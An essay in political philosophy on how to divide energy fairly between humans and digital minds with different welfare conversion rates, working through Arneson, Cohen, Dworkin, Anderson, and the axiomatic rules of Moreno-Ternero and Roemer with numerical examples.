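H could point out that equal welfare between H and D leaves both with good lives, whereas including T leaves everyone with almost nothing. That suggests replacing equality with a guaranteed minimum, say 10 units of welfare each. H would need 10 units of energy to reach it, and D would need 0.1. Without T, 90.9 units of energy would be left, and if they all went to D, D would have 9,100 units of welfare and H would have 10. An egalitarian might accept this if 10 units made for a decent life, but would have to give up the idea that H is owed as good a life as D's.

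T would need 1,000 units of energy to reach the minimum, and there are only 101. If we must bring T as close as possible once H and D have reached it, T gets the remaining 90.9 units but only 0.9 units of welfare. If we exempt minds that can't reach the minimum, the mind with the worst life gets nothing. Setting the minimum in energy avoids both results, since we could easily give each mind 10 units. But this would do T very little good, and the case for equal welfare began with the idea that energy matters only for the good it does.

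### Finding out how well people are doing

Cohen allowed that even if people's happiness is the state's business, the inspections needed to measure it could be intolerably intrusive. He imagined an official from the "Ministry of Equality" asking a citizen whether they were unusually happy that day.

Utilitarians would have to pry at least as much. Sen points out that we can in principle observe how well off someone is, but a utilitarian needs to know how much better off they would be with slightly more resources, which requires guessing about situations that haven't happened.

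Officials could pay for dialysis when a doctor certifies the need, without asking kidney patients whether they are happy. States already pay disability benefits in much the same way. For H and D, officials could use an average conversion rate for each kind of mind. Nobody knows how to infer D's level of welfare from a record of its computations. Officials might still be tempted to collect one, because an inspector could record every computation that D's hardware performs, but this would be far more intrusive than a questionnaire.

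Averages miss individual differences, so a miserable human would get no more than a contented one. That may be an advantage in some cases. Sen imagines a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because he is cheerful by nature or expects a reward in the afterlife. Strict equality of welfare gives him nothing extra, while an official who looked only at his medical records would buy him a wheelchair. Sen used this case to argue that neither welfare nor income fully captures what people need. If the man should have the wheelchair, then someone can have a claim to extra resources even when his welfare is equal to everyone else's.

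## Equal opportunity for welfare, and responsibility for one's conversion rate

Strict equality of welfare gives the shopper who is too lazy to leave Fortnum's the same claim to extra money as the kidney patient. It also compensates people who lose a voluntary bet, or who train themselves, like Louis, to need old claret. Arneson adds someone who could be as well off as others but puts saving the whales ahead of her own interests. The gambler, Louis and the campaigner haven't done anything wrong, since nobody has to spend their life pursuing their own welfare. Even so, Arneson thinks it would be inappropriate to make others raise them back to the average.

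Arneson reached his alternative, equal opportunity for welfare, by separating two questions. One is whether to measure people's shares in resources or in welfare. The other is whether to equalise what people end up with or what they have the opportunity to get. In Arneson's view, Dworkin compared equal opportunity for resources with equal outcomes in welfare, and never considered equal opportunity for welfare.

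### Decision trees

Arneson starts with people entering adulthood. Each person can choose among several actions, each action has possible outcomes with known probabilities, and each outcome brings a new choice. Together these form a decision tree of all the lives the person could lead. The expected welfare of a course of action is the average welfare of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Two people have equal opportunity for welfare when their best courses have the same expected welfare, as do their second-best courses, and so on down to the worst.

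Suppose H and D can each spend their energy carefully, bet all of it with a 40 per cent chance of doubling it and a 60 per cent chance of losing it, or waste half. The table shows the expected welfare of each option.

| | Energy | Careful | Bet | Waste half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, with equal energy | 50.5 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 25.25 |
| D, with equal energy | 50.5 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 2,525 |
| H, with equal opportunity | 100 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
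| D, with equal opportunity | 1 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

Equal opportunity therefore starts with the same division as equal welfare, 100 units of energy for H and 1 for D. Suppose H then wastes 50 of its units and is left with 50 units of welfare, while D has 100. Equal welfare would require D to hand over almost half of its only unit of energy, so D would lose 49.5 units of welfare and H would gain about half a unit. Arneson would let D keep its energy, because H's opportunities were as good as D's.

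In a 1995 postscript, Arneson simplified the test so that it compares only what people could expect if they chose prudently. The original version seems better for minds as different as these. A human who makes a mistake can often recover, but a digital mind that can't pay for its hardware might be deleted the same day. If one mistake would reduce H's welfare by 20 units and D's to zero, D's prospects are worse, even though both could expect 100 units if they chose prudently.

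### Good and bad choosers

People with the same options may still have different chances, because some don't notice the best option, can't work out which it is or lack the willpower to stick to it. Arneson therefore requires options to be "effectively equivalent". Options meet this standard if they are equally good and people are equally able to choose among them, or if a poor chooser has better options that exactly make up for the difference. They also meet it if they are equally good and the poor chooser is to blame for being one.

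Suppose that D always takes the careful course but H, through no fault of H's own, can't resist the bet. H can then expect only 0.8 units of welfare from each unit of energy. Giving H 100.2 units of energy and D 0.8 would make up for this, and each could expect about 80 units of welfare. Closing the casino would sacrifice less welfare. H would lose some freedom but would take the careful course, and both could have 100 units of welfare. Arneson gives similar examples, such as compulsory saving for old age and guardrails at the edge of a cliff, which protect inattentive visitors but do nothing for alert ones.

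Equal opportunity also requires choosing when to compare people's options. Arneson chooses the start of adulthood, but Stanford's *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare* describes an objection from Clare Chambers that whichever moment we choose, opportunities will be unequal at many others. For example, two people may have an equal chance of a college place, but the one who gets it is then better qualified. The choice is even harder for digital minds, because a copy can start life as an adult. If D loses its energy in a bet and someone then copies D, the copy remembers placing the bet but never placed it. The copy seems to deserve a fresh start, but D could then escape its losses by arranging to be copied and deleted.

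Equal prospects don't guarantee that equally careful people do equally well. Lightning may strike one of two people who made the same sensible choices. Arneson discusses a case from the philosopher Brian Barry, in which nurses in a very unequal society have secretly been swapping newborn babies at random, so every baby has the same prospects until the swap. Arneson thinks this society is still far from just, though closer to it than it would be without the swaps. A stricter principle would require equally prudent people to end up with equal welfare, but then someone who lost a voluntary bet could also complain. Arneson found it hard to choose between the two principles. H has a claim under both, because H's low conversion rate was there before H made any choices.

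### Tiny Tim's wheelchair

Cohen developed his criticisms of Dworkin independently of Arneson, but his proposal, equal access to advantage, builds on Arneson's. He uses "access" to mean having both the opportunity to get something and the ability to use that opportunity, much like Arneson's effectively equivalent options. His larger change is to replace welfare with "advantage", which includes welfare as well as resources and physical and mental abilities.

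Cohen's main reason is a case much like Sen's happy disabled man. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, needs so little to be happy that he has excellent opportunities for welfare, so even a defender of equal opportunity for welfare seems to have no reason to buy him a wheelchair. Cohen thinks egalitarians would give him one without first asking how happy he was. If he were surrounded by miserable people they could cure, they might help those people first, but his happiness doesn't cancel his claim to the wheelchair.

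Arneson replied that the example counts only against defining welfare as satisfaction. If being able to get around is part of a good life, Tim is worse off than he feels, and equal opportunity for welfare supports giving him the wheelchair. This is a good reply, but the two views still differ. If D gets 100 units of welfare from each unit of energy on the right account of welfare, Arneson's view gives D only 1 unit of energy.

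Cohen would give D more than that, judging by what he says about Jude. Jude wanted little until he read about bullfights and came to want to visit Spain. Under equal opportunity for welfare he stays poor, because he could have avoided the new taste, while equal resources would give him a full share. Cohen thinks Jude should get the money for the trip, but that it is reasonable to give him somewhat less than others because he gets welfare out of resources so easily. For D, that suggests a share between 1 and 50.5 units. Cohen can't be more precise, because he has no systematic way to weigh a shortage of resources against a shortage of welfare. He admits he is uncomfortable about winning the argument by exploiting this vagueness.

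### Choice and luck

When someone has a disadvantage, Cohen asks whether they could have avoided it and whether they could overcome it now. He imagines Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Dworkin wouldn't subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would, because Paul can't help hating fishing, so his expensive taste is bad luck. H has at least as good a claim as Paul, since nobody chooses to be human.

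Cohen's approach seems to require an answer to the problem of free will. He accepts that we may be "up to our necks" in it and calls that tough luck. He adds that choices can be more or less genuine. For instance, the more someone knew about the consequences of a choice, the less they can complain about them afterwards. Arneson concedes that if hard determinism is true, so that nobody is responsible for anything, his view has the same implications as equal welfare.

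A digital mind doesn't choose its original design, so if its designers gave it a low conversion rate, its claim is as good as H's. Designers may also determine how a mind makes later choices. If they gave D a fondness for gambling, knowing it would lead to losses, D is less responsible for those losses than a human who took up gambling out of curiosity. But a mind that deliberately lowers its own conversion rate is in the same position as Louis.

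### An edit that costs 5 units

A mind that could raise its conversion rate but hasn't is a harder case. Arneson points out that "we are responsible for our preferences" could mean either that everything that shaped them was under our control, which he thinks is never true, or that we can change them now, with some effort or sacrifice. If we can change them, people whose preferences are hard to satisfy may still have a claim, but only up to the point where they could reach the same welfare as others by adapting.

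Suppose two minds, J and K, share 105 units of energy. J gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of energy, and K gets 0.5. An edit that uses 5 units of energy would raise K's rate to 1. Without the edit, they would have equal welfare if J got 35 units of energy and K got 70. With the edit, 100 units are left, and each mind can have 50. The last row shows what happens if K gets 55 units, enough for the edit with 50 left over, but refuses the edit and keeps all 55.

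| | Energy to J | Energy to K | Welfare of J | Welfare of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, equal welfare | 35 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| K accepts the edit | 50 | 55, of which 5 pays for the edit | 50 | 50 |
| K refuses and bears the cost | 50 | 55 | 50 | 27.5 |

Cohen reaches a similar result. He holds that people who can overcome a disadvantage can ask others to subsidise the effort, but they can't demand compensation instead unless overcoming the disadvantage would take more resources than compensating for it. Compensating K without the edit means giving it 35 more units of energy than J. An edit that used exactly 35 units would leave 70, or 35 for each mind, and neither would be better off than under compensation. If the edit takes less energy than that, both minds gain.

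If K refuses the edit and J has to make up for it, J's welfare falls from 50 to 35. If K has to make up for it instead, K's welfare falls from 50 to 27.5. It seems fair for K to do so if the edit would only remove inefficient code, without changing K's experiences or values.

### Edits that change what a mind cares about

An edit could also work by changing what K wants. Suppose K composes music that takes a lot of computation, and the edit would make it prefer card games. Arneson has an example that supports K if it refuses the edit. Two poor tribes receive the same subsidy. One tribe's ceremonies use an expensive psychedelic made from the peyote cactus, and the other's use an alcoholic drink made from a cheaper cactus. If the price of the psychedelic rises, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its ceremonies. Hardly anyone would tell its members to take a pill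 that made them prefer the drink.

It is also unclear whether the edit would make K better off. In his 1989 paper, Arneson defines welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have after thinking calmly with full information, adjusted for how hard their actual preferences are to change. For someone whose tastes are hard to change, a bottle of cheap wine may therefore be a better birthday present than a volume of Shelley. If someone changes their values by thinking more clearly, Arneson counts satisfying the new values for more than satisfying the old ones. But an edit isn't a process of thinking. K's 50 units would measure how well its life went by values that it doesn't have yet and might never have reached by itself. A hedonist can ignore this problem, since they count pleasure from card games as much as pleasure from music.

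Cohen changed his view on such cases in a 2004 essay, which Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009) examines in detail. He distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgmental tastes, which rest on a belief that something is valuable. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to give up a judgmental taste, or never to have developed it, because that would alienate them from something deep in themselves. Dworkin denies people compensation for tastes they identify with, whereas Cohen treats that identification as a reason to compensate them.

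Cohen also clarified that compensation depends on whether people are responsible for their taste being expensive, not on whether they are responsible for having it. Knight illustrates this with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a £2 hamburger, so his money buys him 50 units. Steve gets 10 units from a £10 steak and only 1 from a hamburger. Steve deliberately acquired his taste for steak, but Cohen would compensate him because a steak cost £2 at the time and he had no reason to expect the price to rise. A digital mind that chose a type of chip before its price unforeseeably rose would have the same excuse.

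Dworkin objected that this is equality of welfare under a different name. He argued that people choose to cultivate tastes because of other tastes they never chose, so on Cohen's view nobody would be responsible for the expense of any taste. Knight reaches nearly the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose Jerry tries Diet Coke out of curiosity and gets hooked. He could have avoided this only by acting against his own judgement that the drink was worth trying. If it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their judgement, Jerry has an excuse too, and so does nearly everyone else who chooses a taste.

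K will also have some reason for refusing the edit, even if the reason is only that it dislikes being edited. If any reason is good enough, K gets 70 units of energy again, and its ability to change makes no difference. Knight suggests instead that acting on a value judgement might reduce someone's responsibility, which allows for degrees. K's love of music could justify asking J to give up part of the 15 units of welfare at stake, while a mild dislike of new software could justify very little.

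Cohen had already made one exception in 1989, when he said he would not compensate people for a burden that is so much a part of their commitments that they wouldn't want to be rid of it, such as the guilt that comes with some religions. Someone whose religion requires a monument may have a claim to help if the monument happens to be expensive, but not if it has to be expensive because the sacrifice is the point. Likewise, J owes K nothing for wasteful hardware that K insists on as a form of self-denial.

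Humans might face the same question one day. Suppose H could become a digital mind with D's conversion rate, using negligible energy. Equal shares would then give each of them 5,050 units of welfare, instead of the 100 each now has under equal welfare. If H stayed human and welfare were kept equal, D would have 4,950 fewer units than if H converted. H could reply that the procedure would end the life H values, and might produce a different person who only remembers being H. That is a much better reason than a dislike of new software, but H would be asking D to give up far more than K asks of J.

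### Minds built to be content

Designers can also give a mind a high conversion rate by making it want very little. Under equal opportunity for welfare, as under equal welfare, a higher rate for D leaves more energy for H. People who expect to share energy with digital minds therefore have a selfish reason to build contented ones. D also ends up with more welfare, 100 units instead of the 50.5 it would have had with H's rate, so any complaint it has must be about something other than how much welfare it gets.

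Sen argued in later work that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want only what they can get, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they are doing. This is persuasive for humans, because most of them would want more if they had a realistic chance of it. But a designed mind may never have given up any desires. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could be more unified than human ones, with no suppressed desires beneath the ones their designers gave them. If such a mind is satisfied because fourteen stars exist, it has no hidden desire for anything else.

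A contented mind's life may still lack knowledge, friendship and achievement. On an objective-list theory, it is then doing badly, and its conversion rate is much lower than its satisfied desires suggest. If welfare is satisfaction, however, the mind's contentment cancels its claim to more welfare. Cohen could still say that the mind has a claim to resources, as Tiny Tim does to a wheelchair. This seems right if the mind might later change its interests, as Jude did, but less convincing if it never could.

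Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to engineer digital minds that reliably support rights and privileges for humans. Most people accept that parents teach children to respect them, but many would object to parents who engineered that respect into a child's genes. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. Parents can leave their children's genes alone, whereas programmers can't avoid choosing a mind's preferences, so it may be reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. The engineered child might also feel guilty or frustrated because its other inclinations conflict with the implanted one, and careful designers could avoid such conflicts in a digital mind.

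The first difference shows that programmers have to choose, but not that they may choose in their own favour. A trustee who has to divide an estate still shouldn't keep it for himself. The second difference is a good answer to the worry that engineered loyalty would make minds miserable, but an arrangement can be wrong even if it makes nobody miserable, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argues. When the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954, it cited studies which suggested that segregation made black children feel inferior. Anderson thinks segregation would have been just as wrong if the children had been strong enough to bear it without harm, because it branded them as inferiors.

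By the same reasoning, building D not to mind an inferior status wouldn't make the status acceptable. Whether D's small share of energy signals inferior status depends on why D receives it. Anderson would allow separate schools during a flu epidemic that was far more dangerous to one group of children, because that policy doesn't express contempt. Similarly, it isn't contemptuous to give D less energy because it needs less to live equally well, but it is contemptuous to give it less because its designers made sure it wouldn't complain.

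### Who pays for costly minds?

Someone who builds a mind that needs a lot of energy may be to blame for that need, though the mind itself is not. Arneson favours equal opportunity over equal outcomes because he thinks people should answer for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices. One such consequence is that a mind one has chosen to create will need resources.

Suppose D built T, the mind with a conversion rate of 0.01 whose arrival deprived H and D of nearly all their welfare. H can fairly object to losing welfare because of D's decision. But D has only 1 unit of energy, and giving T all of it would produce only 0.01 units of welfare. Making D liable therefore protects H but does almost nothing for T, who had no part in the decision.

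It would be better to settle how T's needs will be met before anyone creates it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, and suggest that prospective parents might then have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. They think similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. If the bond had to secure 100 units of welfare, it would be 1 unit of energy for a mind like D, 200 for one like K without its edit, and 10,000 for one like T. D couldn't have posted the bond for T, and a richer maker would have had a strong incentive to build a more efficient mind.

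Such a bond would also reward makers for building minds that want very little. A fixed bond of 50 units of energy per mind would remove that incentive, but it would leave T with half a unit of welfare. A rule could require makers to post whichever amount is larger. Some makers would still break the rules or go bankrupt. Most people wouldn't let a child starve because its parents were reckless, and T is no more responsible for existing than a child is. Everyone else would then have to decide how much they could reasonably give T, and recover what they could from its maker.

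### Anderson's criticism

In *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson argued that recent defences of equality were an embarrassment to egalitarians. She called the view that justice requires making up for bad luck but not for bad choices "luck egalitarianism", and counted Arneson, Cohen and Dworkin among its supporters. Arneson (1999) summarises her objections in a reply: people who made bad choices could become destitute and have no claim to help, officials would have to pry into everyone's life to find out who was responsible for what, and those who did get help would be stigmatised as incompetent.

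In a later response, Anderson says she finds the process humiliating because someone with low wages who wants compensation has to prove that they lack talent and haven't just decided to work less. H would avoid most of this if officials used an average conversion rate for humans. But to get 70 units of energy instead of 55, K would still have to show that it couldn't edit itself or had a good enough reason not to, and officials could read its code to check. Arneson had conceded in 1989 that governments would usually be too ignorant, and too likely to abuse their power, to measure people's opportunities for welfare. He thought they could use income or other resources as a rough substitute. That would spare K the inspection, but officials would then miss the differences in conversion rates that H's and K's claims are based on.

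Anderson also objects that if preferences are the measure, private satisfaction can make up for exclusion from public life. A deaf person who was happy at home would then have no complaint about a society that ignored deaf people. Her alternative, democratic equality, guarantees everyone what they need to function as a human being and to take part in civil society and politics. Above that level, she isn't much troubled by inequality unless the rich use their money to oppress others or buy elections. She thinks only envy could make her own prosperous family resent Bill Gates's fortune.

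Arneson objects that when people far above the guaranteed level and people just above it have conflicting interests in a tax policy, justice should favour those who are worse off. He adds that some people can't reach the guaranteed level whatever others spend on them. Anderson replies that the guarantee is an ideal that allows exceptions, but only ones we could justify to everyone, especially to those left worst off. On her view, H has a strong claim to enough energy for a decent human life and to a say in politics. But once H has those, her view provides little basis for deciding whether D should have 100 units of welfare or 5,000.

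### Arneson changes his mind

In *Description of Research*, Arneson explains that he gave up equal opportunity for welfare because of an example he heard from Fleurbaey at a conference in 1996. Bert, a young man, has had a fair share of opportunities. He rides his motorcycle recklessly in a deserted place, without insurance, and has an accident that will leave him in a vegetative state for life. A cheap operation would restore him completely. Arneson thought justice surely required the operation, but his own theory implied that it would be unjust to take anything from others to pay for it.

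D could easily end up in Bert's position. Suppose H has 100 units of energy, D has 1, and D loses its unit in a reckless bet. H could bring D back from zero welfare to 100 by giving D one unit of energy, which would lower H's own welfare by 1. Equal opportunity for welfare gives D no claim to that unit. If H had lost everything instead, D would have to give up 100 units of welfare to raise H's by 1. H and D would be equally at fault, but the case for helping D is far stronger.

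Arneson came to think there are several reasons to help Bert: it does a lot of good at little cost, his life as a whole will go very badly without help, and he has suffered far more than one careless act deserves. The case for helping would be weaker if the operation were expensive, if Bert were an old man who had already had an excellent life, or if he had crashed many times before. It would be stronger if he had been injured while rescuing people from a burning building. Arneson also stopped valuing opportunities for their own sake. He says we would have no reason to provide an opportunity if we somehow knew it would do nobody any good.

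Arneson's new view is a form of prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the larger it is and the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. He adds that it also matters more the less responsible the recipient is for being badly off. He imagines a mountain rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren stuck in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who chose a dangerous route, and drunk tourists who ignored the warning signs. The risks and the number of lives at stake are the same, and the park is about to close, so the choice won't affect how future visitors behave. Arneson thinks the climbers and the tourists have weaker claims than the children because of their choices.

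Anderson would also save the children first, mainly because adults have special responsibilities towards children. If there were enough rescuers, she would save everyone and fine the people who broke the rules. She doesn't want officials to rank people by how responsibly they have lived, and approves of giving a scarce liver to an alcoholic if it would add more years to his life than to another patient's. Her objection is a good reason to keep such judgements out of hospitals, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant when the facts are already plain, as on the mountain.

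She regards Arneson's new view as a moral advance, but complains that he doesn't say how far responsibility should count against need. That gap doesn't affect H and D as first described, because neither chose its conversion rate. To divide energy between them, we would also need to know how much more a unit of welfare matters when it goes to the one who is worse off, and Arneson doesn't specify that weight either.

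## Rules between equal energy and equal welfare

Equal energy gives H 50.5 of the 101 units, and equal welfare gives H 100. Someone who thinks the first is too hard on H and the second too hard on D could pick a number in between, but needs a reason for choosing it. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2010) look for such reasons in *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism* by stating conditions that any fair rule should meet and proving which rules meet them.

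In this model, a society divides a fixed amount of one resource among people who turn it into some outcome at different rates, as when health care spending buys years of life. More of the resource always improves a person's outcome, with no upper limit, and different people's outcomes are assumed to be comparable. A rule has to divide any amount among any group based only on the amount and how well each person converts it, so it can't favour H for being human.

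### No-domination

Under the no-domination condition, nobody may have both more of the resource and a better outcome than someone else. If H gets less than 50.5 units, D has more energy and more welfare than H. If H gets more than 100 units, D has less than one unit of energy and less than 100 units of welfare, so H has more of both. The condition therefore permits any share for H from 50.5 units (equal energy) to 100 units (equal welfare).

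No-domination implies the later version of Sen's Weak Equity Axiom, which is where the lower limit comes from. The upper limit prevents a poor converter from having more welfare than a good one. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think parents follow a rule like this when they spend more time with a child who needs more help to succeed, but not so much that this child becomes more successful than the others.

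No-domination is attractive because people can accept it even if they disagree about whether equality should be measured in energy or welfare. If D had more of both than H, H would be worse off by either measure. But the condition applies only before people make choices they are responsible for. If D lost all its energy in a reckless bet, H would have more of both, and someone who believes in equal opportunity might not think that unfair. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer say that their ethical conditions are justified only for people who are equally deserving.

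No-domination also rules out some limits on T's share. T gets only 0.01 units of welfare from each unit of energy, so if it had less energy than H, it would also have less welfare. When H, D and T share 101 units of energy, T must therefore get at least a third. Capping T at half the energy is acceptable, but capping it at 10 units isn't, because H would then have 90.1. Guaranteeing H and D 10 units of welfare each and giving D the rest of the energy also violates no-domination, since D would have 91 units of energy and H would have 10.

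No-domination can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose a mind V has 1 unit of welfare without any energy, and each unit of energy adds only 0.01. H and V have 10 units of energy to share, and no-domination requires giving V at least 5 of them. Compared with giving H all 10, an even split lowers H's welfare by 5 units and raises V's by 0.05. Dworkin might accept this, because V's claim to the energy is as good as H's, but it is hard to justify to anyone who values energy only for the good it does. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer acknowledge that the condition expresses a special concern for how much of the resource each person gets.

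Moreno-Ternero and Roemer discuss a similar case in which rescuers have limited time to dig out earthquake victims. Saving as many people as possible may require leaving the most badly trapped. But if the aim is fairness to each victim, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think the badly trapped should get at least as much time as the others. Many people would reply that it isn't unfair to save more lives. In their 2004 paper, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer say that they haven't defended the condition, and that doing so would take a full philosophical inquiry.

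### Solidarity

Solidarity requires that when newcomers arrive, with or without resources of their own, the people already there all gain, all lose or all stay as they were. The only exception is that someone who had nothing may still have nothing.

Suppose a government divides energy equally between two minds but equalises welfare among three or more. H and D start with 50.5 units each. A copy of D then arrives with 1 unit, bringing the total to 102. The government now equalises welfare by giving H 100 units and D and its copy 1 unit each. Both divisions satisfy no-domination, but the rule violates solidarity because D loses 49.5 units to H when the copy arrives.

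Moreno-Ternero and Roemer show that solidarity is equivalent to two simpler requirements. If the amount to divide changes and the people don't, everyone's share must move in the same direction. If some people leave with their shares, the rule must divide what remains among the others as it did before. They call the second requirement consistency, but it differs from the consistency condition in Roemer's 1986 theorem, which was about goods already handed out.

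Scanlon objected to the earlier theorem on the grounds that someone who believes in equal resources needn't guarantee anyone's happiness. That objection has less force here because there is only one resource. Nobody's welfare can fall unless their share does, so requiring that nobody's welfare fall is the same as requiring that nobody's share fall.

There are other reasons to doubt solidarity. Suppose H has 91.8 units of energy and D has 9.2, so that D has ten times H's welfare. If a third mind arrives with nothing, solidarity requires both of them to contribute. An egalitarian could reasonably think D alone should support the newcomer for as long as D is better off than H. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer offered no argument that justice requires solidarity. Left-liberal philosophers have hoped to derive a concern for the disadvantaged from premises that almost everyone accepts, such as impartiality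 and rationality. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think this can't be done, and that one has to assume something close to that concern, such as solidarity.

### Equalising an index

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer proved that if everyone's outcome would be zero without the resource, the rules that satisfy both conditions are exactly those that equalise some index, meaning a single score calculated from a person's resources and outcome. The score must rise when both rise and never fall when either rises. Using energy alone as the score gives equal energy, and using welfare alone gives equal welfare.

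To see why an index appears, fix H's share at 50 units and consider all the minds that might share energy with H in divisions where H gets exactly 50. Plot each one's energy and welfare as a point. If one of these minds had more energy and more welfare than another, then by solidarity we could put both in the same society as H, with enough energy for all three to keep their shares. That would violate no-domination. So the points must lie on a curve along which welfare never rises as energy increases. A different share for H gives a different curve, and the curves never cross. All points on a curve have the same index value, just as all points on a map's contour line have the same height.

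A simple index is energy multiplied by welfare. If H has *h* units of energy and D has *d*, H's score is *h* × *h* and D's is *d* × 100*d*. The scores are equal when H has ten times as much energy as D, about 91.8 units to 9.2, which gives D ten times as much welfare as H.

Other indices give welfare more or less weight. In this table the score is energy^(1−*a*) × welfare^*a*, where *a* is the weight on welfare.

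| Weight on welfare | Energy to H | Energy to D | Welfare of H | Welfare of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal energy) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 5,050 |
| ¼ | 76.7 | 24.3 | 76.7 | 2,427 |
| ½ | 91.8 | 9.2 | 91.8 | 918 |
| ¾ | 97.9 | 3.1 | 97.9 | 310 |
| 1 (equal welfare) | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The theorem gives no reason to choose one row over another, and it allows some odd indices. If the score is energy *plus* welfare, H gets about 99 units and D about 2. But measuring energy in units a hundredth of the size makes every energy figure 100 times as large, and the same rule then gives H the equivalent of 67 of the original units and D 34. A fair division shouldn't depend on whether we measure energy in joules or calories. Multiplying energy and welfare avoids this problem, because a change of units multiplies everyone's score by the same factor.

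The theorem excludes some rules that sound reasonable, such as dividing the resource in proportion to how much each person needs to reach some standard level of welfare. In an example from the 2005 paper, one person gets half a unit of welfare from each unit of wealth, and the other's welfare is the square of their wealth. To reach a welfare of 1, the first person needs 2 units of wealth and the second needs 1. If only 2 units are available, the rule gives the first person 4/3 and the second 2/3. The first then has a welfare of 2/3 and the second 4/9, so the person with more wealth is also better off.

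Moreno-Ternero and Roemer believe their result justifies indices already in use, such as the human development index, which combines a country's income with its education and life expectancy. That seems too generous, because the theorem shows only that a rule meeting their conditions equalises some index, not that it should be this one. Also, nobody divides money among countries to make their human development scores equal.

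### Dividing the energy in two batches

The 2010 paper extends the model to people who would have some welfare even without the resource, as V does. Equalising everyone's scores may then be impossible, because one person may start with a higher score than the others can reach. The resource instead goes to whoever has the lowest score until they catch up with the next lowest, and then to both. With this change, the rules that satisfy no-domination and solidarity are still the ones based on an index.

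Moreno-Ternero and Roemer add a third condition, composition. Suppose officials have divided some energy when they discover that there is more. They can cancel the division and divide the whole amount again, or keep the first division and apply the rule only to the extra energy. If they keep it, the welfare each person got from the first batch becomes that person's starting point for the second. Composition requires that each person's total be the same under both methods.

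Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2012), in the published version of *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, report that only two rules satisfy no-domination, solidarity and composition. One divides the resource equally, and the other makes outcomes as equal as possible. These are the top and bottom rows of the table, and every compromise between them fails at least one of the three conditions.

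An example shows what goes wrong with a compromise. Suppose M and N each get 1 unit of welfare per unit of energy, but N starts with 10 units of welfare. The score is energy plus welfare, and there are 10 units of energy.

| | Energy to M | Energy to N |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 units at once | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| First batch of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second batch of 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Total from both batches | 8.75 | 1.25 |

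With a single division, M scores 7.5 + 7.5 and N scores 2.5 + 12.5, which is 15 each. With two batches, M needs the whole first batch to reach N's starting score of 10. When the second batch arrives, M has a welfare of 5 and N still has 10. The rule counts only the energy in the current batch, so M's score no longer includes the 5 units of energy it has already received. M therefore scores lower than it should and gets more of the second batch than N.

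One could defend composition as a requirement of justice, because N's share shouldn't depend on whether the energy is divided all at once or in batches. Without composition, officials who favoured M could also increase its share by releasing the energy in small batches. Ten batches of 1 unit would give M 9.75 units and N 0.25. As the batches get smaller, the compromise approaches equal welfare.

But officials can prevent this by recording how much energy each person has received. If M's score in the second round includes the 5 units it has already received, M and N both start that round with a score of 10. They get 2.5 units each, and their totals are 7.5 and 2.5, the same as with a single division. Composition excludes the compromise only because it requires the rule to ignore earlier allocations. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer describe composition as an operational condition and the other two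 as ethical ones.

Keeping such a record isn't unusual. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose combined claims repeatedly exceed the supply, as when a refugee camp rations food. Its method adds each person's past shortfalls to today's claim, applies an ordinary rule to the result, and adjusts the shares so that nobody gets more than today's claim. Suppose two people each claimed 10 units last month and got 2 and 8. This month each claims 10 again, and there are 10 units to share. Their adjusted claims are 18 and 12, so a proportional rule gives them 6 and 4. Ignoring last month would give them 5 each, which seems less fair.

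Composition also does less to settle H's share than the theorem suggests. If the score is energy multiplied by welfare, H gets ten times as much energy as D from every batch, however one splits the 101 units into batches. The product rule fails composition only in other cases, such as when people have different starting points. Officials who will only deal with minds like H and D could use the product rule without keeping a record. So composition is mainly a convenience, and it isn't a good enough reason to give up every compromise between equal energy and equal welfare.

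### The priority view

In their earlier papers, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer called no-domination "priority", after Parfit's idea. But Parfit's priority view, like Arneson's later one, gives more weight to benefits for the worse off and has no rule about shares of resources. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim report Parfit's point that this extra weight doesn't depend on comparing people. Someone high on a mountain finds it harder to breathe, whether or not anyone else is lower down. In the same way, a benefit to H matters more if H's life is going badly, even if D doesn't exist.

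Parfit illustrated the view with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, where its sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where its healthy child would flourish. In the city, the healthy child would have 20 units of welfare and the sick child 10. In the suburb, they would have 25 and 9. The total is higher in the suburb, but someone who gives enough priority to the worse off will choose the city.

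To say how much priority is enough, we need a formula. Adler and Norheim describe one that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970 for incomes and that others have since applied to welfare. A person with welfare *w* adds this much to the value of the outcome:

*w*^(1−ρ) ÷ (1−ρ), or ln *w* if ρ = 1

The number ρ sets how much priority the formula gives to the worse off. When ρ is zero, the formula is utilitarian, and as ρ grows, the formula approaches leximin. Parents who use this formula would choose the city if ρ is above about 1.9.

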